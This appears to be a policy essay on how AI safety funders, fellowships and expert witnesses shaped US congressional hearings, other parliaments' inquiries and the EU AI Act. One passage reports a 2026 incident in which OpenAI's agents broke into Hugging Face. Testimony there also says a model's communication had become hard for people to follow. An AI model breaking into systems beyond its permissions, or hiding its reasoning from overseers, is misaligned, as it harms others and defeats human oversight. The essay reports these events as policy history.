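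Brendan Bordelon, who reported the story for Politico, described a subtler kind of influence in an interview with Schreckinger (2023), *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*. He said that Open Philanthropy often attaches few conditions to its funding beyond naming an area of research, but that its money was so plentiful that Washington experts who doubted its focus on existential risk were reluctant to say so on the record. He had also obtained a recording of a meeting at which RAND employees expressed unease about RAND's AI work. On this account, a donor can influence policy debate without telling researchers what to conclude. If it pays many institutions to study one question, they will discuss that question a great deal, and officials may mistake the volume of discussion for agreement among experts.

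This is probably the strongest criticism, though it is hard to check because it depends on people who would not speak publicly. Open Philanthropy answered that it funds many groups that don't share its concerns about catastrophe. Civil-rights organisations were also making their own case to Congress. In late September 2023 the ACLU, the Algorithmic Justice League and others held a briefing that Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji still thought the other side had far more money and was much better organised.

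### Disclosure and independence

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He asked people to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through a foundation that looked independent. Tim Stretton of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight wanted a stricter rule that would bar fellows from working on any subject where their funder had a policy interest.

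Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the programme had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing them. Horizon also named the fellows on its website. But in a document from August 2022, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also promised ideological diversity and did not require any particular worldview, and some fellows have since published essays against apocalyptic arguments and heavy regulation. Horizon apparently did not test applicants' beliefs, although early applicants would have known what interested the funder.

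Stretton's rule would exclude most fellowships that focus on a particular subject, because foundations usually pay for experts on issues they care about. Skaggs's request would be much easier to meet. Horizon could publish how much it receives from each donor, and congressional offices could say who pays each fellow. In 2023, Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

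Cruz took up the complaint in 2024. The Washington Examiner reports that he wrote to federal agencies with concerns that AI fellows were shaping policy "to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people". He asked RAND to identify everyone who had advised the government on the executive order, and everyone at RAND whose pay had come from another organisation since January 2021. These questions were reasonable because the order had the force of law.

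The rest of his letter to RAND is less careful. It calls Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither company controls or funds it. It lists Matheny as an Anthropic trustee, although he had stepped down in December 2023, which Anthropic said was to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Much of it argues that the order was part of a plan to censor Americans. RAND has said its guidelines stop funders from influencing its analysis. Buchanan says in his defence that he followed every ethics rule, "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", and held his post under a law that Trump has also used to hire AI experts.

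### Who else pays for experts

Horizon and Open Philanthropy both pointed out that other organisations pay for congressional fellows. The closest comparison is TechCongress, which had placed 140 technology experts by February 2026, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman provided its first funding. It has since stopped taking corporate donations and relies on foundations such as Knight and Ford. It is also wary of applicants who want to work only on AI, so its fellows have less obvious ties to one donor's cause.

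The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists to Washington for fifty years. In *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023), the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie says he proposed a special AI cohort to the head of AAAS over dinner in July 2023, while he was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI. Six fellows were in Senate offices by October. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 per cent of the cohort's funding, and Horizon added $150,000. Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows, also took AAAS fellows.

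According to AAAS, the companies had no say in who was chosen or where they went. Stretton still objected, comparing the arrangement to banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee. The AAAS cohort shows that what Horizon was doing was common in Washington, but not that it was harmless. In one respect the cohort was a more obvious conflict of interest than Horizon's program, because the companies themselves were paying.

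Congress accepts such help because it has few technical staff of its own. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and budgets for permanent staff have tightened. Travis Moore founded TechCongress after working for a congressman and having to ask a large technology company to explain a cybersecurity bill. He says two-thirds of his fellows would like to stay in Congress but just under a third can. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, sees a drawback in fellows leaving after a year or two and taking what they have learned with them.

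If the fellows left, company lobbyists would probably fill much of the gap. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 23 times the cost of Horizon's first cohort. Meta alone spent $26 million in 2025, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. The comparison is rough, because the companies also lobby on many issues other than AI, and a fellow who works in a senator's office for a year has better access than most lobbyists.

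Industry also pays for aides to travel. Shaw (2026) describes in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* how a nonprofit tied to the technology industry flew a dozen of them to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia and other companies that wanted Congress to block state AI laws. Another group, whose leadership includes lobbyists for OpenAI, has paid for trips to San Francisco, Los Angeles and London, according to Sludge's *AI lobbyists are flying congressional staffers around the country on luxury trips* (2026).

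### Licensing as a test

The most serious accusation is that experts funded by Open Philanthropy promoted rules that would enrich its donors. Licensing is the best case to examine, because in 2023 several of these experts wanted to require companies to get the government's permission before building advanced AI.

In April 2023, the month of RAND's AI grant, Alstott emailed a detailed licensing plan to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. The plan would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems, and he said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He noted that it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep it, and his name, off the public internet. RAND explained that the plan was unfinished. Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee, and Paul Scharre of CNAS, a past recipient of Open Philanthropy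 money, also advocated it publicly. Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley then included licensing in their framework for an AI law.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also asked Congress for licensing. But the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017 was a grant, and it received no shares in return. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, whose co-founder Jack Clark said in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Judging by public positions, the experts agreed with a company in which their donor had no stake and disagreed with the one he had backed. Altman and Moskovitz did have another business tie, as Altman had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016.

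A company can of course gain from a rule it opposes. Raji expected licensing to entrench the leading companies, because few others could cope with it. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy argued the opposite. Rules for frontier models would fall on companies that already had vast resources, he wrote, and give an advantage to start-ups building less dangerous systems. Much of the disagreement is about who would need a licence. Suppose that getting one costs $10 million, an invented figure:

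| Company | Annual budget | Cost if every developer needs a licence | Cost if only frontier developers need one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established leader | $2 billion | 0.5% of budget | 0.5% of budget |
| Challenger training its first frontier model | $200 million | 5% | 5% |
| Start-up building small models | $10 million | 100% | Nothing |

Levine is right about the start-up, provided the law sets a high threshold and keeps it high as computing gets cheaper, but Raji's objection holds for the challenger, which pays a share ten times as large as the leader's under either design. Delay could hurt the challenger more than the fee, because a leader can keep selling its existing models while it waits for permission. A company that publishes its models for anyone to download might not get a licence if the regulator insisted on control over who uses them. So licensing would probably have protected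 Anthropic and OpenAI from some competition, whatever Clark thought of it.

That still doesn't show why the experts supported it. People who believe a model could help someone build a biological weapon have an obvious reason to want licensing, whoever pays them. Most awkwardly for Horizon, its fellow in Blumenthal's office came from OpenAI, and the senator's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was working on the licensing plan. But Altman had proposed licensing in May 2023 at a hearing Blumenthal chaired, so the senator did not need a fellow to tell him about it. Congress never passed the plan.

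### Anthropic's friends and Moskovitz's shares

Reports in 2026 turned to limits on chip exports. The Washington Examiner pointed out that Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's $124 million first funding round in early 2021, at about the time Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House. The two men then worked on limits to chip exports, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep such limits. But CSET's researchers were already arguing for controls in 2020, before Anthropic existed, which counts against corruption as the explanation.

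In the opinion column *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, Wilcox (2026) adds that Anthropic has since hired Tarun Chhabra, the former CSET fellow who pressed for the controls with Buchanan. Employment is a closer tie than a shared donor, but Anthropic might have hired Chhabra simply because he agreed with it, so we can infer little from the hire about why he held his views while in government.

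Wilcox and others now apply the complaint well beyond government staff. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reports that Anthropic's allies support organisations that warn about AI's harms. Wilcox names the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which receives money from Moskovitz's philanthropy and has placed fellows in newsrooms such as the Guardian's. Such a link is a good reason to look for slanted coverage, but it does not prove that the coverage is slanted. It is fair to ask for disclosure here too, and Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* asks the same of safety groups that spend on elections.

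In 2023 the funders mostly denied that there was a problem. Levine called it "misguided" to think that money motivated Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees, and Moskovitz promised to put any return from Anthropic back into his philanthropy. In 2025 he transferred his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

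Since the transfer, Moskovitz's charity profits if policy favours Anthropic, rather than Moskovitz personally. The charity can spend the gains on more fellows and think tanks, so a grant-maker that wants to influence AI policy now has a direct interest in one AI company's share price. Selling the shares would remove that interest, and should have become easier since Anthropic listed on the stock market in autumn 2026, at a valuation Wilcox puts at roughly $1.5 trillion.

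## What did they gain from legislative hearings?

Congressional committees publish their witnesses' names and testimony, while a fellow's work in a senator's office leaves little public record. From 2023, people from AI safety groups regularly testified to Congress, and some senators proposed strict rules for frontier AI similar to those the witnesses wanted. Congress had not passed any of these proposals by early December 2026.

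### Who chooses the witnesses

The chair of a congressional committee, who belongs to the majority party, makes the final decision on who testifies. Since 1970 the minority party has had the right to call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing, but it often gets only one witness. For example, the U.S. House witness list for one hearing in 2023–24 labels Rumman Chowdhury, a Harvard fellow, as the "Minority Witness". At least two of the other witnesses represented software industry groups.

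Legislators hold hearings partly to learn about a subject. They also use them to show that respected people support a bill, and to put facts and promises on the public record, where staff, journalists and courts can find them later. Testifying suits charities, because technical advice that a committee has requested in writing doesn't count toward the cap on their lobbying.

*How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, covers 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018, about ten per hearing. Federal officials made up a quarter of the witnesses whose affiliation is known. Companies and trade associations supplied about 15 per cent, and think tanks and universities together 8.5 per cent. Their share has grown over time, but Congress now hears about a fifth as many witnesses as in the late 1970s.

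Committees call think tanks, universities and officials more often when they are exploring an issue without a bill. When they are considering a bill, they turn more to unions, trade associations and membership groups. Ban and colleagues explain that a chair who has not yet taken a position wants analysis, while one with a bill to pass wants to know who will support it. A think tank therefore has its best chance of testifying before there is a bill. Its testimony can still influence a bill written later, but other groups have the advantage in getting called to hearings on that bill.

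Committees also invite more think tanks and universities, and fewer officials, when the president belongs to the other party. But they may need experts on their own staff to know which outside experts to invite. After Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, the committees that had relied most on in-house expertise invited far fewer scientific and technical witnesses.

### From 2016 to 2023

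On 30 November 2016, six years to the day before ChatGPT's release, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Ted Cruz held one of the first congressional hearings on AI as a whole. The witnesses came from Microsoft, a NASA laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University, a cancer centre and OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than a year old. Nobody from an AI safety think tank testified. Cruz was already worried about losing the lead in AI to China and Russia. Most of the discussion covered what AI could do and how government could support it.

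By the spring of 2023, committees wanted to hear about the dangers of AI. The U.S. Senate (2023) lists three witnesses at a hearing on 8 March: Jason Matheny of RAND, Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University and the head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), Matheny told the senators that the expertise needed to assess AI was concentrated in private companies. In April he warned another Senate panel that large models could help people develop biological weapons, according to FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023).

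A House panel also met on 8 March. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which campaigns for AI rules based on human rights, testified that the country lacked the laws and expertise it needed. CAIDP (2023) reports that the Republican chair, Nancy Mace, agreed in her closing remarks that the country was not ready.

The best-known hearing was on 16 May, when OpenAI's Sam Altman asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee to regulate his industry. One senator admitted that Congress was "not designed" for rapid technological change, according to the law firm Akin Gump (2023). Bloomberg Law's *AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation* counted eight more hearings and three Senate briefings soon afterwards. At a House Science Committee hearing in June, the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, mentioned misinformation, discrimination and cybersecurity before adding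 that some people "have even posited existential risks" (transcript on Tech Policy Press). Existential risk was the safety groups' main worry, but she presented it as other people's opinion.

### Twenty-one witnesses

Altman's hearing was the first of six on "Oversight of AI" that the same subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed 15 hours of recorded testimony from all six. She labelled each witness by the interest they represented, then grouped passages of one to six lines into themes, looking for ideas that companies put forward and senators took up.

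Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry. She gives their number as 21 in one place and 16 in another, with ten of the 16 from industry. Her appendix names 21 people, and a recount using her own labels gives industry's share as follows:

| Who counts as industry | Witnesses | Share of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Only people she labels purely as industry | 8 | 38% |
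| Also people with a second label, such as academia | 11 | 52% |
| Also former industry staff | 13 | 62% |

Industry was the largest group on all of these counts, but "overwhelmingly" is too strong. The broadest count includes some of the industry's critics, such as William Saunders, who had left OpenAI and testified about its failings. It also includes Helen Toner of CSET, presumably because she had been on OpenAI's board, where she voted to remove Altman. Of the 21, only Toner and Stuart Russell, of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, worked for an AI safety group.

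Leach finds three assumptions that companies and senators shared. The first is that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman said future systems might help cure cancer, though current ones could not. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, later described curing cancer as one of AI's "enormously productive uses". Russell shared this assumption and valued human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more. The second is that nobody can stop AI. Nvidia's chief scientist and Senator Cory Booker both said the genie was out of the bottle. Leach calls the third "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies must stay ahead because their technology carries American values.

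Her quotations show that senators and companies shared these views, but not that the senators got them from the companies. American politicians have linked technology to progress and national strength for generations. She also doesn't report how often each idea came up, so it is hard to tell how dominant the ideas were.

Leach is most persuasive on the Future of Life Institute's proposed pause. At a hearing in July 2023, Blumenthal said he did not think a pause was going to happen, although two of the three witnesses, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, had signed the letter asking for one. But she goes too far in concluding that he would not consider any regulation to slow AI or limit its developers, because less than seven weeks later he proposed requiring them to have a licence.

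### From testimony to a licensing plan

At that July hearing, Bengio told the subcommittee that AI could match human abilities within years or decades, much sooner than he had once believed. He and Russell had several requests. On 8 September, Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a short framework for an AI law:

| Request in July | Framework in September |
|---|---|
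| A regulator and independent audits (Bengio and Russell) | An independent body to license and audit developers of advanced general-purpose models and high-risk systems |
| A right to know whether one is dealing with a machine (Russell) | Included |
| A kill switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves (Russell) | Not included |
| More research on safety and on defences against rogue AI (Bengio) | Not included |

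The senators' text included much of what the two scientists wanted, but others had asked for the same things. Altman had proposed licensing to the subcommittee in May. CSET links the senators' licensing proposal to its own director's testimony in June, when he told the House Science Committee that a new agency might have to license AI software. The senators also used the phrase "safety brakes", which Microsoft had used in its policy proposals that spring. That phrase is more distinctive than the idea of a licence, so the evidence that Microsoft influenced the text is at least as good as the evidence that any of the safety researchers did.

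Other parts of the framework came from older disputes about technology companies. The law firm Crowell's summary, *Oversight of AI*, notes that the framework would have let people harmed by AI sue its developers. The senators also wanted to clarify that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what users post, does not cover AI.

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy (2023), but Congress never passed the framework. In September 2025 he and Hawley introduced a narrower bill that would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Altman had already changed his position by then, telling senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that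 a year later he was urging Congress to reject such approvals and pay for testing by the Commerce Department instead.

### Three think tanks on one panel

On 19 September 2023, a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats heard only from think tanks. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023) lists Jeff Alstott of RAND, Dewey Murdick of CSET and Gregory Allen of CSIS. Ban and colleagues would expect think tank witnesses at this kind of hearing, because the subcommittee was exploring a subject rather than a particular bill.

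RAND's private drafts probably shaped Biden's October 2023 executive order more than Alstott's five minutes before the subcommittee did. His testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), may have had more influence on the senators who heard it, including Maggie Hassan, who chaired the hearing, and Mitt Romney, the senior Republican. In April 2024, Romney and three colleagues published a plan to reduce extreme risks from AI, including biological and nuclear ones. That December, the four senators and Hassan introduced a bill to create a Commerce Department office to review frontier models.

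The dates are consistent with the hearing having influenced both senators, but they had probably asked for a hearing on threats because the subject already worried them. The bill expired when that Congress ended two weeks later, and Romney retired.

### Schumer's closed forums

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer preferred private meetings. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI's Threats and Promises Are Rare Unifying Issue in US Senate* (2023), he had recruited Senators Heinrich, Rounds and Young to help him before Altman testified. Between September and December 2023 they held nine "AI Insight Forums", closed to the public and the press.

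Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates, Altman and the heads of Google and Microsoft attended Schumer's first forum, along with union leaders, civil-rights advocates and researchers such as Deborah Raji. When Schumer asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI, everyone raised a hand. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, attended the second forum. The eighth, on 6 December, was partly about "doomsday scenarios". Participants included Bengio, Russell and Malo Bourgon, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as well as people who thought these fears were exaggerated, such as the computer scientist Andrew Ng.

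One participant told Fortune (2023) that the senators were well informed and that about 80 congressional staff were taking notes. Groups like Bourgon's rarely had such access. But the Republican Hawley and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren complained that the secrecy let technology executives talk to senators without facing hard questions in public. Some participants published written statements, but without full transcripts outsiders cannot tell which arguments changed anyone's mind.

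Schumer's group published a "roadmap" in May 2024. It asked Senate committees to consider when developers should have to test models before release, but left the drafting to them. Its most definite request was for non-defence spending to reach at least $32 billion a year, though AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives that sum as a three-year total. As AP points out, Congress did little to follow up. Several groups that work on present harms, including the AI Now Institute, published a rival report accusing the senators of favouring industry.

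### The turn towards China

Chamber of Progress' *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023) summarises the group's study of 28 hearings that year. The group used an AI model to sort lawmakers' remarks by topic. Republicans were far more likely to raise China and American competitiveness, and Democrats to raise discrimination, misinformation and jobs. Early in the year members talked about a new federal agency, but by the end they preferred to address specific harms sector by sector.

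Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, says its corporate partners have no vote on its positions, but many companies would welcome the conclusion that Congress had lost interest in an agency. The trend was also less consistent than the summary suggests, since Blumenthal and Hawley proposed their oversight body in September. But the difference between the parties helps explain what happened when Republicans took control of Congress in 2025.

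The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had a witness at three House hearings between April and June that year. The first was about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had surprised Washington in January. The second was about European and state rules, and the witness asked Congress for a moratorium on state AI regulation, then part of the House's budget bill. The third was about using more AI in government. R Street concluded that winning an "AI Cold War" had become one of Congress's main concerns.

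Safety researchers could still get a hearing if they talked about national security. In March 2025 RAND's Jim Mitre told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the first country to develop AGI might suddenly gain a "wonder weapon" in cyberspace, according to The Washington Times (2025). In June the House committee on competition with China heard from Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which lobbies on the risks of superintelligence. Such arguments interest members who care about China, but they can also give those members a reason to speed up AI development.

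### After the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They published their findings on 26 August. Two weeks later Hawley, who now chaired a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation and cited the findings in a six-page letter to Altman. He asked 16 detailed questions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*, and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer.

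METR's influence is unusually easy to trace here because Senator Hawley named it as his source. But he went beyond its findings when he wrote that OpenAI had known its agents were misbehaving and had let the test continue. METR had not established when the company found out. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) explains that the researchers looked mainly at one week of activity and did not review OpenAI's own investigation. Hawley acknowledged these limits and used them as a reason to demand more documents.

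A Senate hearing on "Rogue AI" took place on 30 September, and Altman declined to attend. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) quotes five witnesses, three of them from AI safety groups: Chris Painter of METR, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Only two of the 21 witnesses in the 2023–24 series came from such groups.

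Hobbhahn wanted independent testing throughout a model's development, and wanted developers to keep its reasoning readable by humans. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, asked him how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways people could not clearly follow. "Minus 12 months," he replied, because researchers had already seen this in an OpenAI model the year before. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) gives a forecast that is harder to check, an about 50 per cent chance that companies will automate the whole research process by the end of 2028.

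The senators disagreed about what to do. Joni Ernst, a Republican, objected that China would not pause if the United States did. Gallego doubted that a government that censors the internet would let AI agents operate unchecked. Hawley seemed most interested in making developers pay for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, developed this idea further, suggesting that developers be held liable without proof of fault in the worst cases.

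A city council had more success than Hawley in getting the companies to attend. On 5 October, representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath in New York. Three of the companies agreed to come only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own’* (2026). SpaceXAI, Musk's company, stayed away even after a subpoena. None of the representatives who testified could quantify the risk of catastrophe.

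Other committee chairs in Congress had different priorities. On 1 December a House panel discussed how AI was improving American lives, according to the title of the House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026). Two days later the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive about how its chips were reaching China, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* lists four witnesses for a 10 December hearing on AI and encryption, including one from the AI Now Institute.

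Some proposals that witnesses had made years earlier were popular by 2026. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists continuous independent testing, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" among the main ideas in Congress. In 2023 Russell had asked for a kill switch for systems that break into other computers, which OpenAI's agents did three years later. It is hard to credit his testimony with the revival, because a kill switch is an obvious response to runaway software, but he had put the idea on the record before those break-ins.

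AP found no consensus on which ideas should become law or whether federal rules should override state rules. Members had not even decided whether to create a new Senate committee for AI. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a joint committee of both chambers, mainly because of the danger that AI will automate its own development. The Center is a generalist centre-left think tank, so that worry had spread beyond the safety groups.

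When Democrats take over Congress in January 2027, their chairs will choose the witnesses. The pattern that Ban and colleagues found suggests that they will invite more think tanks and universities, because the president will belong to the other party. The chairs may also find some companies more willing to accept limits. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive asked Congress to let the government halt the development of dangerous models. But Trump still opposed anything that might slow the industry, and he could veto a bill.

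### Committees in Britain, Canada and Australia

Think tanks can contribute to parliamentary inquiries more easily than to congressional hearings. British, Canadian and Australian committees usually invite written evidence from anyone and publish most of it. They then normally issue a report with recommendations, and the government is expected to reply, whereas congressional hearings often lead to neither a report nor a reply.

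The House of Commons science committee began an inquiry into AI governance in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. In January 2023, Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford, told MPs that superhuman AI could kill everyone. That August, the committee included an "existential" challenge in a list of twelve that the government should address. A House of Lords committee heard similar warnings, but in February 2024 it judged fears of extinction exaggerated and said the government had become too preoccupied with a narrow view of AI safety.

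Canada's government introduced an AI bill in June 2022, and after ChatGPT's release ministers proposed amendments to cover general-purpose AI. When Bengio testified in early 2024 to the House of Commons industry committee, which was considering the bill, he urged it to act quickly. But the bill died in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament.

In November 2024, an Australian Senate committee recommended a dedicated AI law that would treat general-purpose models as high-risk. Good Ancestors, an Australian charity concerned with catastrophic risks, was among those that had submitted evidence. A year later the government decided to rely mainly on existing laws, but it agreed to set up an AI safety institute, which Good Ancestors had also campaigned for.

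## What does the EU AI Act show about influence before and after ChatGPT?

The EU's AI Act is a broad law that binds companies, and officials drafted it partly before and partly after ChatGPT's release. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Under the EU's usual procedure, the Commission writes a proposal, and the Council (the member states' ministers) and the European Parliament each adopt their own version. The three institutions then settle the final text in negotiations called trilogues. Many of the drafts are public, so we can compare them with what AI safety groups requested at the time.

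EU governments agreed to regulate general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many tasks, before ChatGPT appeared. Afterwards, the Act's duties more closely addressed the dangers that most worried safety groups.

### One seat among 52

In March 2018 the Commission invited applications for a High-Level Expert Group on AI. According to EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the group's tasks included writing ethics guidelines and helping to prepare legislation. The Commission chose 52 people from about 500 applicants. Most of the members listed in VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board* came from companies such as Google, IBM and SAP. One member was Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who co-founded CSER and the Future of Life Institute. Two CSER researchers also advised the group, according to CSER's *EU ethics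 guidelines published*.

In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta count 26 members from companies and their lobby groups, half of the total. Ten represented consumer and civil-rights organisations, and only four were ethicists. One of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, had the job of drafting "red lines" with a fellow member from the retailer Zalando. They wanted to rule out research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated facial identification and AI systems that operate in disguise. Industry members had the term "red lines" deleted.

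Metzinger and others also wrote a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems becoming independent of people. Here the opposition came from fellow academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who threatened to leave the group if the section stayed. The April 2019 guidelines mentioned these risks only in a footnote, which added that many members thought them unrealistic. Metzinger called the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud" but also thought them the best in the world, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*.

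The group did influence the Act. The Commission said it derived its requirements for risky AI systems from the guidelines. The April 2021 proposal also included weaker versions of three of the four red lines, but it left out the long-term risks. It banned social scoring by public authorities, restricted live facial recognition by police and required that chatbots be identified as machines.

### What 505 organisations wanted

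Tallberg and colleagues drew their 505 submissions from 1,216 replies to the Commission's 2020 consultation. They excluded 460 that did not identify the sender, 132 from private citizens and 119 from outside the EU. About 40 per cent of the rest came from business.

Respondents had rated the importance of six concerns about AI, such as discrimination, and six possible legal requirements, such as human oversight. The researchers averaged each set of ratings, then used regression models to estimate a typical score for each type of organisation. On a scale from 1 to 5, the results were:

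| Type of organisation | Concern about AI | Support for strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGO | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other, including unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses' views differed more from those of other groups in countries with strong AI industries. Technology companies seemed less worried about AI than other businesses, but wanted about as much regulation.

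The study is less useful for judging the influence of safety groups. It counts them among academics and NGOs, and none of the twelve questions was about general-purpose AI. Many scores are so close to 5 that they can't distinguish an organisation that wanted moderate rules from one that wanted drastic ones. Most importantly, the replies record only what organisations told the Commission, and officials may have ignored them. Tallberg and colleagues acknowledge that some organisations may prefer other channels. For example, a lobbyist with direct access to a commissioner's office has little need to answer a questionnaire.

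### From an exemption to duties

The European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) proposed to regulate uses of AI. Its first article lists bans on certain practices, requirements for high-risk systems and transparency rules. Whether a system was high-risk depended mainly on its intended purpose, so software sold for ranking job applicants was high-risk, while software sold for recommending films was not. OpenAI's GPT-3, then ten months old, could help with either task, but the proposal placed no duties on developers of general-purpose AI as such.

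The Future of Life Institute responded to the European Commission's proposal on 4 August 2021. According to *Literature note on Future of Life*, a reader's summary of its paper, the institute wanted developers to assess all of a system's intended uses and its foreseeable misuse, and wanted the law to cover harm to society as a whole. Six days later, CSER published *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021), which welcomed the proposal but suggested that its classification of high-risk systems might need to adapt over time.

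The Council's first compromise text went in the opposite direction. Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, drafted the text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2021), after 18 governments had sent written comments. It added Article 52a, under which selling or using a general-purpose AI system would not in itself trigger any of the Act's requirements.

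In March 2022 the Future of Life Institute published replacement articles in *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022). Its main requests fared like this:

| Request in March 2022 | Council's position, December 2022 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for developers of general-purpose AI | Yes, if the system may have high-risk uses and the developer has not ruled them out | Yes, with stricter duties for the most capable models |
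| Assessment of foreseeable misuse and new risks | Partly, through the rules for high-risk systems | Only for the most capable models |
| Safety information for companies that build on the system | Yes | Technical information, with an exemption for many open models |
| Assessment by an outside body before release | No, developers assess themselves | No |
| Power for the Commission to add whole new areas to the high-risk list | No | No |

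The institute said very little about catastrophe in making its case. It cited a language model's bias against Muslims, and warned that small European companies would have to pay to make American models comply. It took the second argument from ALLAI, a Dutch organisation co-founded by Virginia Dignum, who had threatened to leave the expert group over long-term risks. People who dismissed concerns about superintelligence could therefore still support duties for general-purpose AI.

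The institute defined general-purpose AI with a list of examples, from image and speech recognition to question answering and translation. It seems to have taken the list from the Slovenian text, which used it to describe the systems to be exempted. The appearance of nearly the same list in the Council's definition of December 2022 is therefore weak evidence that officials copied the institute. The institute also acknowledged that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had already suggested a version of its recommendation.

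France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and proposed duties for general-purpose AI in May. Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), published the same month, mentions that France was considering renumbering the article, so the institute was following the talks closely. Ministers adopted the Council's position on 6 December, six days after ChatGPT's release, but officials had finished the text in November.

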